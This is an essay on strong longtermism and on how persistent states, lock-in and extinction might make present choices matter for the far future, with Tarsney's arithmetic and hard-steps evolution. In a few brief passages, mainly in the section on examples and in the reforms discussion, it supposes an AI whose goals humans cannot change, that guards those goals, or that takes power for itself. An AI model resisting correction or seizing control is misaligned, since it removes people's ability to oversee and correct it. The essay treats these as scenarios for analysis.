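# Extinction, attractor states and lock-in: how present choices might predictably shape the far future

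## Why effects fade, and the proposed exception

Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of at least some of our present choices. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, call it "strong" to distinguish it from the milder view that the far future deserves particular concern. By "far" they mean everything from roughly a century after the choice. The argument starts from the number of people who may still be born and the moral premise that joy and pain matter equally whenever they happen. These give us a reason to act only if some present action makes the far future predictably better or worse, and most of what people do seems to make no such difference for long.

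Longtermists propose an exception for actions that change which of a few very long-lasting conditions the world settles into. Human extinction is the clearest candidate for such a condition. Others are a civilisation secure against extinction and a world governed indefinitely by one fixed set of values.

### Actual and expected effects

The expected value of an option is the average of the values it might produce, weighted by their probabilities. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. They calculate the expected number of future people the same way. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years for which the Earth should stay habitable, with ten billion people living in each century, then the expected number of future people is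 at least 100 trillion, over ten thousand times the number alive today.

Actual effects can keep spreading even when expected effects fade. Someone who steps into the road delays a few drivers by a few seconds. The drivers get home at slightly different times, and sooner or later one of them conceives a different child from the one who would otherwise have been born. That child has descendants, so the change spreads for as long as there are people. Greaves and MacAskill, in the 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, accept that such consequences almost certainly outweigh the immediate ones. But the pedestrian cannot tell whether the changes will do more good or more harm. The good and bad possibilities roughly cancel, so the expected difference in value between crossing now and crossing a minute later is close to zero.

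Washing out happens when this expected difference shrinks so fast, as one looks further ahead, that the far future no longer affects the choice. The difference need not reach zero. If the expected advantage of one action over another halves every twenty years, everything beyond the first century makes up about 3% of the total, and extending the future from a thousand years to a billion adds almost nothing. An advantage that lasted could be far smaller and still matter more. A 1% chance of a billion more years is worth ten million years in expectation, or 100,000 centuries, so the far future would dominate even if the advantage in each later century were only slightly more than one hundred-thousandth of the first century's. In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill regarded washing out as the most serious objection to their view, and they grant that it happens for many decisions, such as whether to click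 one's fingers.

The effects of many worthwhile decisions probably fade too. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, gives the example of curing a child's blindness. The child grows up to earn more, her parents have time for other work, and the benefits pass to people who never meet her. In a growing economy, those benefits may even compound. But much of what they lead to would have happened anyway. Beckstead notes that if Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, and that in general future people can solve for themselves many of the problems we might solve for them.

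The remaining benefit is faster progress, which helps only for a limited time. Greaves and MacAskill imagine that the world reaches in 2029 the level of progress it would have reached in 2030, and that everything afterwards also comes a year early. Each later generation is slightly better off until conditions level off, after which the head start helps no one. The total gain equals the difference in value between a year at the end of history and a year now. It is modest if conditions level off near the present level and enormous if they level off far above it. If civilisation also ends a year early, there is no gain, and the world loses the value of the year 2029.

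### Persistent states

Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball blown around a putting green by gusts of wind. While the ball rolls back and forth on the turf, a small nudge soon stops mattering, but once the ball drops into a hole, it stays there. A nudge that makes the ball more likely to fall into one hole than another therefore has a lasting effect.

Greaves and MacAskill define a persistent state precisely. They start with the space of all conditions the world could be in at a single moment, down to the finest detail. The history of the universe is a path through this space. A persistent state is a set of these conditions such that, given how the world works, once the world is in the set, the expected time before it leaves is extremely long. The world can still change a great deal within the set. "Humans exist", for example, includes peace and war, plenty and famine.

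They propose that an effect will not wash out if three conditions hold. First, there are two or more persistent states that differ significantly in value. Second, the world is not yet in any of them but might settle into one in the foreseeable future. Third, people can do something now to change the probability that it ends up in a better state rather than a worse one. People don't need to foresee the details of life a million years from now, only which state the world will be in and which state is better.

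The leading example, extinction versus survival, does not fit the recipe neatly, because humanity already exists and so the world is already in one of the two states. The example can still work if "survival" means a secure condition not yet reached, or if humanity would last a very long time once it got past some particular danger. Either way, it needs a further claim about how risk changes over time.

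The paper's criterion also loosened between versions. The 2019 version describes "attractor states", in which the world tends to remain for an extremely long time. The 2021 version instead describes "persistent states", and requires only that the *expected* time be extremely long. A state that will very probably end within a century can meet this requirement, because a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years adds a million years to the expected time. Human survival could therefore be a persistent state in the 2021 sense without being an attractor state in the 2019 sense.

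"Attractor" has a narrower meaning in the mathematics of dynamical systems, where it is a set of conditions that a system moves towards from anywhere in a surrounding region, called its basin of attraction. On the green, the bottom of the hole is the attractor and the dip in the turf around it is the basin, so a ball that crosses the edge of the dip rolls in without another push. An absorbing state, a term from probability theory, is one that the system has zero probability of ever leaving, like a hole so deep that no gust could lift the ball out. A shallow hole on a windy green is only persistent, because a strong enough gust will eventually blow the ball out. The exit rate is the probability per hour of such a gust.

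The social usage is looser than this. Greaves and MacAskill's definition requires a tendency to stay in a state but no pull towards it, so extinction can qualify even if nothing draws humanity into it. There is also no agreed set of equations for how civilisations change, so calling a world government an attractor rests on arguments about what would keep it in place rather than on a calculation. "Persistent" is a better word, since even extinction is not strictly absorbing on their account. They call the chance of humanity re-evolving minuscule but not zero.

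### How the idea developed

This idea predates the terms now used for it. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would end a history that might otherwise run for another billion years.

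Bostrom's concept of existential risk covers extinction and any other threat of permanent and drastic damage to the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth. Humanity might survive but never reach technological maturity, meaning the greatest productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly attain. It might reach maturity with flaws that cannot be fixed, or reach it without such flaws and later ruin its prospects. Bostrom's rule of thumb for altruists, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids all such catastrophes.

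Maxipok divides futures into acceptable and catastrophic ones. In the same year, Beckstead focused more broadly on the general trajectory of civilisation over millions, billions and trillions of years. Averting an existential catastrophe is an extreme case of what he calls a trajectory change. Teaching the next generation slightly better values might be a small one, and he reckons that making the future even one millionth better in expectation would be worth a great deal. He modelled the idea on path dependence in the social sciences. For example, typists still use the QWERTY keyboard largely because earlier typists learned it.

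Beckstead concedes that people often cannot predict such changes. Nobody could have foreseen the long-term consequences of Jesus's life. The US Constitution was plainly important when it was drafted, but it would have been hard to say in advance which measures to press for. He therefore leans towards indirect means such as better education and better political systems. His concession weakens the case for small trajectory changes, because an effect whose direction nobody can foresee cancels out in expectation, however long it actually lasts.

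Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 paper supplied the general recipe, along with three examples that do not depend on extinction:

- **Climate change.** Warming might slow growth indefinitely, reduce the population that the planet can support, or destroy species and reefs for good. The authors were unsure whether this is a true attractor state, since the main cost might turn out to be a limited period of adaptation.
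- **World government.** One might grow out of the United Nations, follow a third world war, or come from a single country's dominance. It would have no foreign rivals, and surveillance and AI-controlled police could protect it from revolt, so the values in its founding constitution might bind people indefinitely.
- **Artificial general intelligence.** Software that pursues a goal can copy itself and so need not die, and humans would probably find its goals very hard to change once it was acting in the world.

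Their sample calculation for world government assumes a 1% chance that one forms within a century. It also assumes that $1 billion of grants would raise the well-being of the average later life by 0.1%, with a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts until civilisation ends. If a quadrillion lives are still to come, $10,000 of those grants does as much good as saving 100 lives, while the same sum given to a malaria charity saves about three. The multiplication is right, but the 0.1% chance of lasting is what is in dispute, and they simply assume it.

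The 2021 version dropped climate change. Among futures in which civilisation continues, it concentrated on those where an artificial superintelligence takes power for itself or an authoritarian leader uses one to make an ideology permanent. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023, cited by others as 2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions staffed by AI could hold to chosen values for millions of years.

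In his later *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill responds to the objection that history has always been changing and almost nothing has had lasting, predictable effects. He replies that a roulette ball moves wildly and still ends up in one slot. This shows that present turbulence is compatible with later stability, but not that stability is likely, because a roulette ball settles only when friction has used up its energy. MacAskill has to show that the sources of social change, including death, invention and conquest, will run out in a similar way, and he spends most of the essay trying to do so.

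### Three definitions of lock-in

By this time "lock-in" had become the common word for the world entering such a state, but writers defined it differently. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and defines lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. For Finnveden and colleagues, an important feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then, and if afterwards a much smaller set of possibilities has more than a trivial probability. MacAskill prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence, which covers any effect that could easily have gone otherwise, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future.

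A ruler with unchallenged power over the whole world, whom medicine had freed from ageing, might make one religion compulsory. If she were entirely content with that law, she would never repeal it, even though she could do so at any time.

It is unclear whether the religion is locked in on Ord's definition, because the ruler's subjects cannot change the law but she easily could. The answer depends on whose abilities count, and Finnveden and colleagues avoid the definition for that reason. The question is even harder if the ruler is an AI system whose makers built it to dislike certain changes, since it is unclear whether such a system really has the option of making them.

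The religion is locked in by their own definition. They take the relevant probability to be the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations, and that observer would predict that the ruler will not change her mind. The lock-in happened when she won power if her rivals would have imposed something else, but earlier if every serious contender meant to impose the same religion. They acknowledge as a drawback that their definition does not distinguish a rash ruler who makes her first opinion permanent from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to.

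MacAskill thinks this is the best definition of lock-in, but sees no sharp line between lock-in and a large amount of predictable path-dependence. He likes the broader term partly because "lock-in" suggests a state with no way out, which excludes rulers who could change course but don't. The broader term also covers cases in which much remains open. If the ruler has some curiosity and might convert to another faith or give up her throne in a few centuries, the religion is not locked in. But her rise would still count as persistently path-dependent in MacAskill's Forethought essay, because a dictator is more likely than an open society to entrench herself and less likely to encounter an argument against her own views. Her victory therefore changes the expected value of the far future.

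Greaves and MacAskill's recipe depends on the probability that the world leaves a state, whatever the reason it stays. A ruler who will not change course therefore keeps the world in that state just as surely as one who cannot. The well-informed observer's estimate of the probability of leaving would already include any real chance of persuading her.

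## The arithmetic of lasting differences

Greaves and MacAskill's recipe doesn't specify how long a difference has to last before it outweighs what the same effort could achieve now. The philosopher Tarsney tries to work this out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He considers attempts to put the world into a better state, S, that it would not otherwise have been in. S might be the survival of civilisation or something smaller, such as constitutional protection for a particular right.

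The value of such an attempt depends on four conditions. Three are familiar from the recipe, and Tarsney calls them importance (S is significantly better), tractability (people can make S significantly more likely) and persistence (the world tends to stay in S). The fourth, complement persistence, is easier to overlook. A world outside S must have been likely to stay outside. If campaigners win a right ten years before others would have won it, they have gained only ten years of that right, even if it lasts for a million years.

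Tarsney thinks the case for longtermism is most likely to fail on persistence or complement persistence, for two reasons. First, simple estimates of the value of preventing extinction exceed any near-term benefit by many orders of magnitude. Doubts about importance or tractability seem unlikely to close so large a gap, but doubts about persistence can, because they compound every year, like a discount rate. Second, doubts about how long the benefits last count only against longtermism, while near-term charity is also weakened if deliberate attempts to change the world usually fail or do less good than people hope.

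He adds that the problem is mostly a lack of knowledge. Someone who knew the exact chances of every outcome of every possible action could surely improve the far future. They could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. The rest of us may be unable to tell which reforms would last, or how to make them last.

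### Two states and two exit rates

The simplest version of the calculation has only two states, one good and one bad. Let *a* be the yearly rate at which the world leaves the good state, and *b* the yearly rate at which it leaves the bad one. If *P* is the probability that the world is in the good state, *P* falls as good worlds turn bad and rises as bad worlds turn good:

d*P*/d*t* = −*aP* + *b*(1 − *P*)

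Two actions give the world different starting values of *P*. Call the difference between them *D*. Both values obey the equation above, so subtracting one equation from the other gives the equation for *D*, and the constant term *b* cancels:

d*D*/d*t* = −(*a* + *b*)*D*

A quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size shrinks exponentially. An initial difference *d* is therefore *d*·exp(−(*a* + *b*)*t*) after *t* years. If each year in the good state is better than a year in the bad one by an amount *v*, the total expected gain is *v* times the area under this curve:

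total gain = *d*·*v* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose an action raises the probability of the good state by one in a million. If the world leaves the good state at a rate of one in a million per year and never leaves the bad one, the action is worth one year of *v*. If the bad state is extinction, that is one year of civilisation's entire value. Now suppose the world also leaves the bad state at a rate of one in 10,000 per year. The good state lasts as long as before, but the action is worth less than four days of *v*, because the world would probably have recovered without it. If instead the bad state is permanent but the world leaves the good one at a rate of 1% per year, the action is worth less than an hour of *v*.

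How long a difference lasts depends only on the sum of the two rates, so it is limited by the less persistent state. Making a good institution a thousand times more durable has almost no lasting effect if the world would soon have adopted it anyway.

### Nullifying events

To interpret the sum, imagine two copies of history, one in which a grant prevented human extinction and one in which it failed to. Later, a war might destroy civilisation in the first copy, leaving both worlds empty. Alternatively, a new intelligent species might evolve in the second copy and build a civilisation, leaving both worlds inhabited. In either case, the grant no longer makes any difference.

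Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events. A negative event puts the world into the bad state and a positive event puts it into the good state, whichever state it was in before. "Exogenous" means that the agent's choice does not affect how likely the events are, so a civilisation's own wars can count. The difference lasts until the first event of either kind. If events arrive at a constant combined rate *r*, the probability that none has happened by time *t* is exp(−*rt*), which is the two-state formula with *r* in place of *a* + *b*.

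### How low the rate has to be

Tarsney applies this to a choice between two grants of $1 million. One pays for public health programmes in poor countries and yields 10,000 years of healthy life in expectation, based on figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell. The other pays for research on preventing pandemics that could end civilisation. For the second grant, he counts only effects after the year 3022, a thousand years after he was writing, and he generally chooses inputs unfavourable to it.

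To estimate how much the research grant helps, he supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the millennium by one percentage point by working on nothing else for the whole thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so he estimates that the grant raises the chance by two trillionths of one percentage point, or one in 50 trillion. He considers this far too pessimistic. Other writers' estimates, by his conversion, are about three times to five million times as high.

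In Tarsney's steady-state model, humanity stays in the solar system for up to 500 million years, and each year is worth six billion years of healthy life, roughly today's total. The research grant then beats the health grant only if nullifying events arrive less than about once in 80 million years (*r* below 0.000000012 a year). Even if such events never arrived, the research grant would do only six times as much good as the health grant. Tarsney finds the threshold extremely demanding, since the annual chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone exceed it. The threshold rises in proportion to the grant's chance of success and the value of each future year. If the grant buys one chance in ten billion, and the future solar system contains a hundred times as much value as today, the threshold is 0.006 a year, or one event every 170 years or so.

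In the cubic-growth model, people start to settle other stars in 3022 and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume they occupy grows as the cube of time. Tarsney assumes that each star supports 300 million people with lives about as good as happy lives today. He also accounts for stars being much more densely packed in the Milky Way than beyond it. Under these assumptions, the research grant has the higher expected value if nullifying events occur less often than about once in 7,400 years (*r* below 0.000135).

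The table gives Tarsney's results for the research grant as multiples of the value of the health grant.

| Nullifying events per year | Humanity stays in the solar system | Humanity settles other stars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
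| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

In the solar system, a rate of nullifying events (*r*) ten times lower makes the difference last ten times as long and so multiplies the gain by ten, until the 500-million-year limit starts to matter. Among the stars, the same change can multiply the gain by 10,000, because the difference also reaches a civilisation a thousand times larger. Growth slows once settlers have filled the Milky Way. If Tarsney has underestimated the grant's effect on survival by a factor of 10,000, the threshold for *r* rises only about tenfold. The cubic model's result therefore depends much more on *r* than on the size of the grant's effect.

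At one event per 100,000 years, 99% of the gain comes within the first million years, so little of it depends on the most remote future. Tarsney suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

The largest gap in the calculation concerns the first thousand years. In a 2022 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that the nullifying events start only in 3022, so anyone sceptical about persistence has to grant a thousand years of it. Tarsney defines the grant's effect as the change in the probability of survival *at* that date, so any earlier losses should already be part of his one chance in 50 trillion. But he reached that figure by guessing what a total human effort could achieve, without modelling the losses. They could be large, depending on the annual rate. A difference made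 today shrinks by a factor of 22,000 over a thousand years at 1% a year, while more than a third of it remains at 0.1% a year.

Friedman and colleagues also point out that an effect can fade without any single event cancelling it. Suppose someone teaches a generation of leaders how to avoid nuclear war, and their successors forget the lessons. This matters less for extinction than it might seem, because if the lessons prevent a war that would have killed everyone, humanity is still alive after the successors forget them. The forgetting limits how much risk the teaching removes, which is a question of tractability. But when a reform helps only while people follow it, gradual neglect destroys the benefit itself.

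### Reforms compared with survival

Tarsney suspects that nullifying events are much more frequent for reforms of institutions and values than for preventing extinction. Later generations can undo a reform relatively easily, or introduce it themselves if the first attempt fails. In the steady-state model, a reform with a nullification rate of 1% a year would need to be 10,000 times as important or tractable to match a survival measure with a rate of one in a million a year. In the cubic model, the factor is almost 40 trillion.

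In the paper he offers this as an intuition, but he argues for it in an earlier talk, *Can we predictably improve the far future?* (Tarsney, 2019). Initials carved deep into a rock in an empty field might last a million years, he observes, partly because nobody else has a reason to remove them. Longtermists look for important things that people can change, but other people will want to change those things too. For example, whoever loses power under a constitution has a motive to rewrite it. Extinction is unusual because it matters enormously but leaves nobody to reverse it.

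The argument is persuasive for the kinds of institutions that have existed so far. It is inconclusive for institutions that could suppress every attempt to change them, and Tarsney himself mentions that a superintelligent AI might guard its goals against copying errors for billions of years. The argument also does not count against reforms that work by reducing the risk of extinction. If a treaty prevents a fatal war and then lapses, its main effect continues for as long as humanity survives.

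### Uncertainty about the rate

Nobody knows what the rate of nullifying events will be, so the expected duration of a difference has to be found by averaging the durations under each possible rate, weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that the rate is 1% a year, in which case a difference lasts about a hundred years, and a 0.1% chance that it is one in a million a year, in which case it lasts about a million. The expected duration is 99.9% of a hundred years plus 0.1% of a million years, or about 1,100 years, and nine-tenths of that comes from the very unlikely low rate. Averaging the rates instead gives just under 1% a year, which wrongly implies a duration of about a hundred years.

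Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved a general result of this kind about interest rates. A discount factor is what a future dollar is worth today. Weitzman argued that when the interest rate is uncertain, one should average the discount factors rather than the rates. As the horizon gets longer, the rate implied by that average falls towards the lowest possible rate, because the factors for all higher rates become negligible in comparison. Economists have argued over whether to treat interest rates this way, but the averaging is uncontroversial here because the factor is the probability that no nullifying event has happened yet.

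Tarsney explains the same effect in terms of evidence. A long period without a nullifying event is a reason to think such events are rare. In the example above, a thousand years without one would raise the probability of the lower rate from 0.1% to about 96%. So although he assumes that the true rate never changes, the rate we should expect falls the longer the world goes without a nullifying event.

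If the possible rates extend down to zero, the expected total may have no upper limit. Weitzman (2011) found this in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, using a model of global warming with a significant chance of extreme temperatures. Even an infinitesimal probability of discount rates near zero pushed the expected loss towards infinity. Tarsney avoids infinite totals by giving the future an end date. In the cubic model, this is when the last stars burn out, in about 100 trillion years.

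If the future has an end date, the effect of uncertainty about the rate depends heavily on whether civilisation grows. Suppose that every rate between zero and 1% a year is equally likely and the future lasts 500 million years. In the steady-state model, this uncertainty raises the expected duration modestly, from 200 years at the average rate to about 1,600 years. In the cubic model, the lowest rates dominate almost completely, because the difference still exists when civilisation is at its largest only at those rates.

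This lets Tarsney reach a favourable result from small probabilities. He argues that it would be overconfident to give less than a one-in-a-thousand chance to the settlement of other stars or, if settlement happens, to a nullification rate of one in a million or lower. Together these give a one-in-a-million chance of a future in which the research grant does 47 million times as much good as the health grant. That possibility alone makes the research grant 47 times as good in expectation. If he also allows small chances of faster travel and of stars surrounded by computers that each run 10²⁵ happy simulated lives, the research grant becomes more than a hundred billion times as good in expectation.

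Friedman and colleagues object that this includes enormous good futures but leaves out equally enormous bad ones. Computers on that scale could simulate suffering as easily as happiness. In a footnote, Tarsney assumes without argument that the remaining possibilities have a value of at least zero on average. Friedman and colleagues think the good outcomes probably outweigh the bad, and they do not expect the omission to change his conclusion. But the conclusion still depends on that judgement about value as well as on the low rate.

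### The charge of fanaticism

Many people distrust expected value when a tiny probability of an enormous payoff decides the choice. Philosophers call being willing to follow it even then fanaticism. Tarsney's rough test for it is to remove the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability at each end, and see how much must be removed before the preferred option changes. With his pessimistic inputs, the research grant's advantage might depend on outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. With more favourable but still reasonable inputs, one might have to ignore outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻⁸ or more before the health grant won. He concludes that longtermism withstands the objection about prediction if one simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it does so only if one accepts fanaticism.

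Friedman and colleagues support this objection with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an unimaginably large reward by supernatural means. Someone who accepts every gamble with a high enough expected value should pay, because the stranger can always promise more, but hardly anyone would. The critics infer that most people who use Tarsney's argument must ignore probabilities below some limit, and they suspect that his figures fall below it. For those people, the case depends on whether the money has a much better chance of success than one in 50 trillion.

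His calculation combines two kinds of small probability. The grant's chance of making a difference is tiny partly because the grant is small. A million similar grants would have roughly a million times the chance, so a large group of donors could reasonably act on it together. But the chance that nullifying events are extremely rare does not grow with the number of donors, and if these events are common, the whole group's effort is soon undone. The more serious charge of fanaticism therefore applies to someone who thinks a very low rate of such events is almost certainly false but still lets that possibility decide the question. It has much less force against someone who thinks a low rate is fairly likely.

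### A buried object and a random walk

Tarsney mentions two cases at the edges of this framework. In one, he buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground. He can be reasonably confident that it will be there in a million years and would not have been there otherwise. Persistence and complement persistence are both very high, but *v* is zero, so the total gain is zero. People can make predictable differences that last for a million years, but it is difficult to make one that matters.

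The other case is an unbiased random walk. Suppose the quality of a society's moral values moves one step up or down each period, with equal probability. A reformer who moves it from +2 to +3 raises its expected position by one step at every later time. Yet the society leaves +3 in the next period, and nothing keeps it nearby. If value is proportional to position, the reform has a permanent expected benefit even though there is no attractor or persistent state.

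Effects fade in the two-state model because the probability of being in the good state tends towards the same figure, *b*/(*a* + *b*), wherever it starts. The random walk has no such figure to return to, but even a weak pull towards some normal level would make effects fade there too. If society closed 1% of its distance from that level in each period, less than 1% of the reformer's lead would remain after 500 periods. Limits on how good or bad values can become have a similar effect. On a ladder of 100 rungs, where any step past either end fails, the lead disappears over several thousand steps.

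The result is different if the walk stops permanently at either end, making the top and bottom absorbing states. On a ladder numbered from 0 to 100, a society on rung 50 has an even chance of finishing at the top, and one on rung 51 has a 51% chance. The reformer's single step has made society one percentage point more likely to end up permanently in the best state instead of the worst. A small improvement in values could therefore matter forever if society later settles into one of two extremes before some pull towards the middle erases the lead.

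## Whether extinction is permanent

Extinction is the standard example of an absorbing state, like the end rungs where that walk stops for good. Biologists often model a population as a count that rises by one with each birth and falls by one with each death. Every birth needs a living parent, so once the count reaches zero it stays there.

In many of these models the count is also certain to reach zero eventually. *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011) surveys cases in which a population fluctuates for a very long time before it dies out. Suppose that every animal in a herd has an even chance of dying each winter, independently of the others, and that any survivors breed back to the original number by autumn. A herd of ten dies out in about one winter in a thousand, and a herd of a hundred in about one in 10³⁰. Both herds look stable, but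 they are certain to die out eventually if nothing else changes.

An equation for the herd's average size leaves out chance, so it shows the population holding steady forever. But according to *Quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic processes with an absorbing state*, the only truly stationary state in a finite system of this kind is the absorbing one, which here is extinction. In *Quasi-stationary distributions for structured birth and death processes with mutations* (2009), competition for limited resources makes extinction certain. Once such a population has settled into its usual range, its risk of extinction is the same every year, so that risk is an exit rate like those in the two-state model.

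A population that falls to zero stays there only if nothing comes in from outside. Animals from a neighboring valley may repopulate an empty one, or another species may evolve to live as the lost one did.

### The species, the planet and the region

The extinction of *Homo sapiens* would be about as close to permanent as any real-world state can be, because no humans would be left to produce more. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" broadly, to include any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even if they belong to another species or are not biological. Extinction in their sense therefore means that no such descendants remain either.

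If humans died out, however, another intelligent species might still evolve on Earth, and settlers from elsewhere might one day occupy even a lifeless Solar System. Someone who cares only about humanity can ignore these possibilities, but they matter to anyone who cares about how many good lives there are, whoever lives them. Tarsney takes this broader view in his pandemic example, where the target state is that the region of the universe reachable from Earth contains some intelligent civilisation. The rise or arrival of another intelligent species then counts as a positive nullifying event.

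### MacAskill's estimate

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill thinks that if humans die out but most other mammals survive, another species is more than 50% likely to rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none does, or if all life on Earth dies, he thinks aliens are around 50% likely to eventually settle our part of the universe.

If both figures are exactly 50%, the chance that both replacements fail and the region stays empty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Preventing human extinction then makes the difference between a civilisation and none in only a quarter of cases, and in the rest it determines which civilisation lives here. If the replacements would be just as good as we are, preventing extinction is therefore worth 75% less than it would be in an otherwise empty universe.

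If *R* is the probability of a replacement and *q* is its average value as a multiple of human civilisation's, the value of preventing extinction is the simple estimate multiplied by 1 − *Rq*. The table uses MacAskill's estimate of 75% for *R*.

| Average value of a replacement (human civilisation = 1) | Value of preventing extinction, compared with no replacements |
| --- | --- |
| −0.5 (worse than nothing) | 138% |
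| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 1.33 | 0% |
| 2 | −50% |

MacAskill says that anyone who favours preventing extinction must believe that the alternatives would not be much better than human civilisation. By his own figures, preventing extinction has no benefit if they are just a third better. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* gives arguments on both sides. Humans seem unusually compassionate among Earth's animals, and if morality has no basis beyond the attitudes of those who hold it, other civilisations are less likely to pursue what we value. But advanced civilisations might converge on similar goals, and a human one might cause more suffering than others.

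The prospect of replacement can reduce the value of preventing human extinction, but it does not reduce the value of making a surviving human civilisation better. If the replacements are as good as we are, improvement becomes four times as important relative to prevention as it would otherwise be. *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* similarly concludes that Bostrom's maxipok rule, which makes avoiding disaster the priority, loses much of its force if there are morally valuable aliens.

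The 75% reduction also depends on an assumption about survival. Suppose that humanity, once past the present danger, would last another million years on average, and that a new species would take 200 million years on average to evolve. The exit rates in the two-state formula are then one in a million and one in 200 million a year, and the chance of re-evolution lowers the value of preventing extinction by only half a percent. Humans would almost certainly be gone before the new species appeared, so it could evolve whether or not extinction was prevented now. Replacement greatly lowers the value of preventing extinction only if human civilisation would otherwise have lasted long enough, or spread far enough, to take the new species' place.

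### Would intelligence evolve again?

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime. He could see no connection between the pace of evolution and how long a star burns, so he asked how long intelligence usually takes to evolve. If it usually took much less time than the Sun lasts, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it took about the same time, the match would be an unexplained coincidence. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than the Sun lasts. By his reasoning, most planets like ours never produce observers, and on the few that do, intelligence evolves unusually fast, before the star dies.

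His explanation was that evolution must pass through one or more "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the time available. If a step has a small, constant chance of happening each year, its chance of happening within a period *T* is roughly proportional to *T*. The chance that *n* such steps all happen in order is then roughly proportional to *T*ⁿ. On the rare planets where all the steps happen, they occur at random times and divide the period into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length.

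The length of the last gap gives a rough count of the hard steps. Hanson, Martin and colleagues, in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), take the Earth's habitable period to be 5.4 billion years, with 1.1 billion still to come, which suggests about four steps. The first gap, of about 0.4 billion years before life appeared, suggests about twelve, and they adopt six as a middle estimate. Carter had originally proposed one or two, because he thought that life on Earth had another five billion years. His later paper is titled *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

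MacAskill's first figure depends on which of these steps evolution would have to repeat. The most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. If humans disappear and other mammals survive, only the last step has to happen again. If a catastrophe sterilises the planet, evolution would have to repeat all of them in a fifth of the original time. With six hard steps, the chance of success would then be about 1/14,000 of what it was when the Earth first became habitable. MacAskill warns in a footnote that the most likely ways for intelligent life here to end would also threaten other life.

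Even one hard step could invalidate his estimate. If the Earth has a billion years left and the step has the same chance of happening each year, the probability that it happens in time exceeds 50% only if the average wait is less than about 1.4 billion years. The probability is about 10% if the average wait is ten billion years, and about 1% if it is 100 billion.

On the hard-steps model, the fact that mammals produced humans within 66 million years of the dinosaurs' extinction does not rule out a much longer wait for another intelligent species. Among planets where intelligent life evolves, the average gaps between steps are the same however hard the steps are. A step that usually takes ten billion years and one that usually takes a trillion would leave similar records, because observers exist only on planets where every step succeeded.

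*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) disputes the inference that an evolutionary breakthrough is improbable because it happened only once. Other lineages may have made the same breakthrough and died out without a trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, in the ancestors of algae and plants, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done so independently 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known.

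A successful innovation can also prevent its own repetition. The first organisms with it may occupy the available niche, or change the environment so that others can't repeat it. Life may be an example, since photosynthesis eventually filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which life began. Human-like intelligence might also have evolved several times among our relatives before our ancestors drove the others to extinction. Whether they did this to the Neanderthals is still debated.

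Mills and colleagues attribute the long delay before humans evolved to changes in the Earth rather than to low odds. Judging by the highest-altitude permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of the present level of oxygen, and open fires need about 88%. The atmosphere did not reliably reach such levels until about 400 million years ago, after 91% of the Earth's history had passed. So if human evolution had to wait for oxygen, Carter was wrong to think that nothing could have delayed an otherwise likely event.

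On this account, human extinction would remove the main obstacle to a successor by leaving the niche vacant. The oxygen would remain, and many other animals already have some of the necessary abilities. Crows and octopuses use tools, and wolves and monkeys follow one another's gaze. But these abilities may not often come together in one species. Animals have had enough oxygen for 400 million years, and we know of only one industrial civilisation, although Mills and colleagues point out that traces of a much older one might be hard to recognise. They present their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it.

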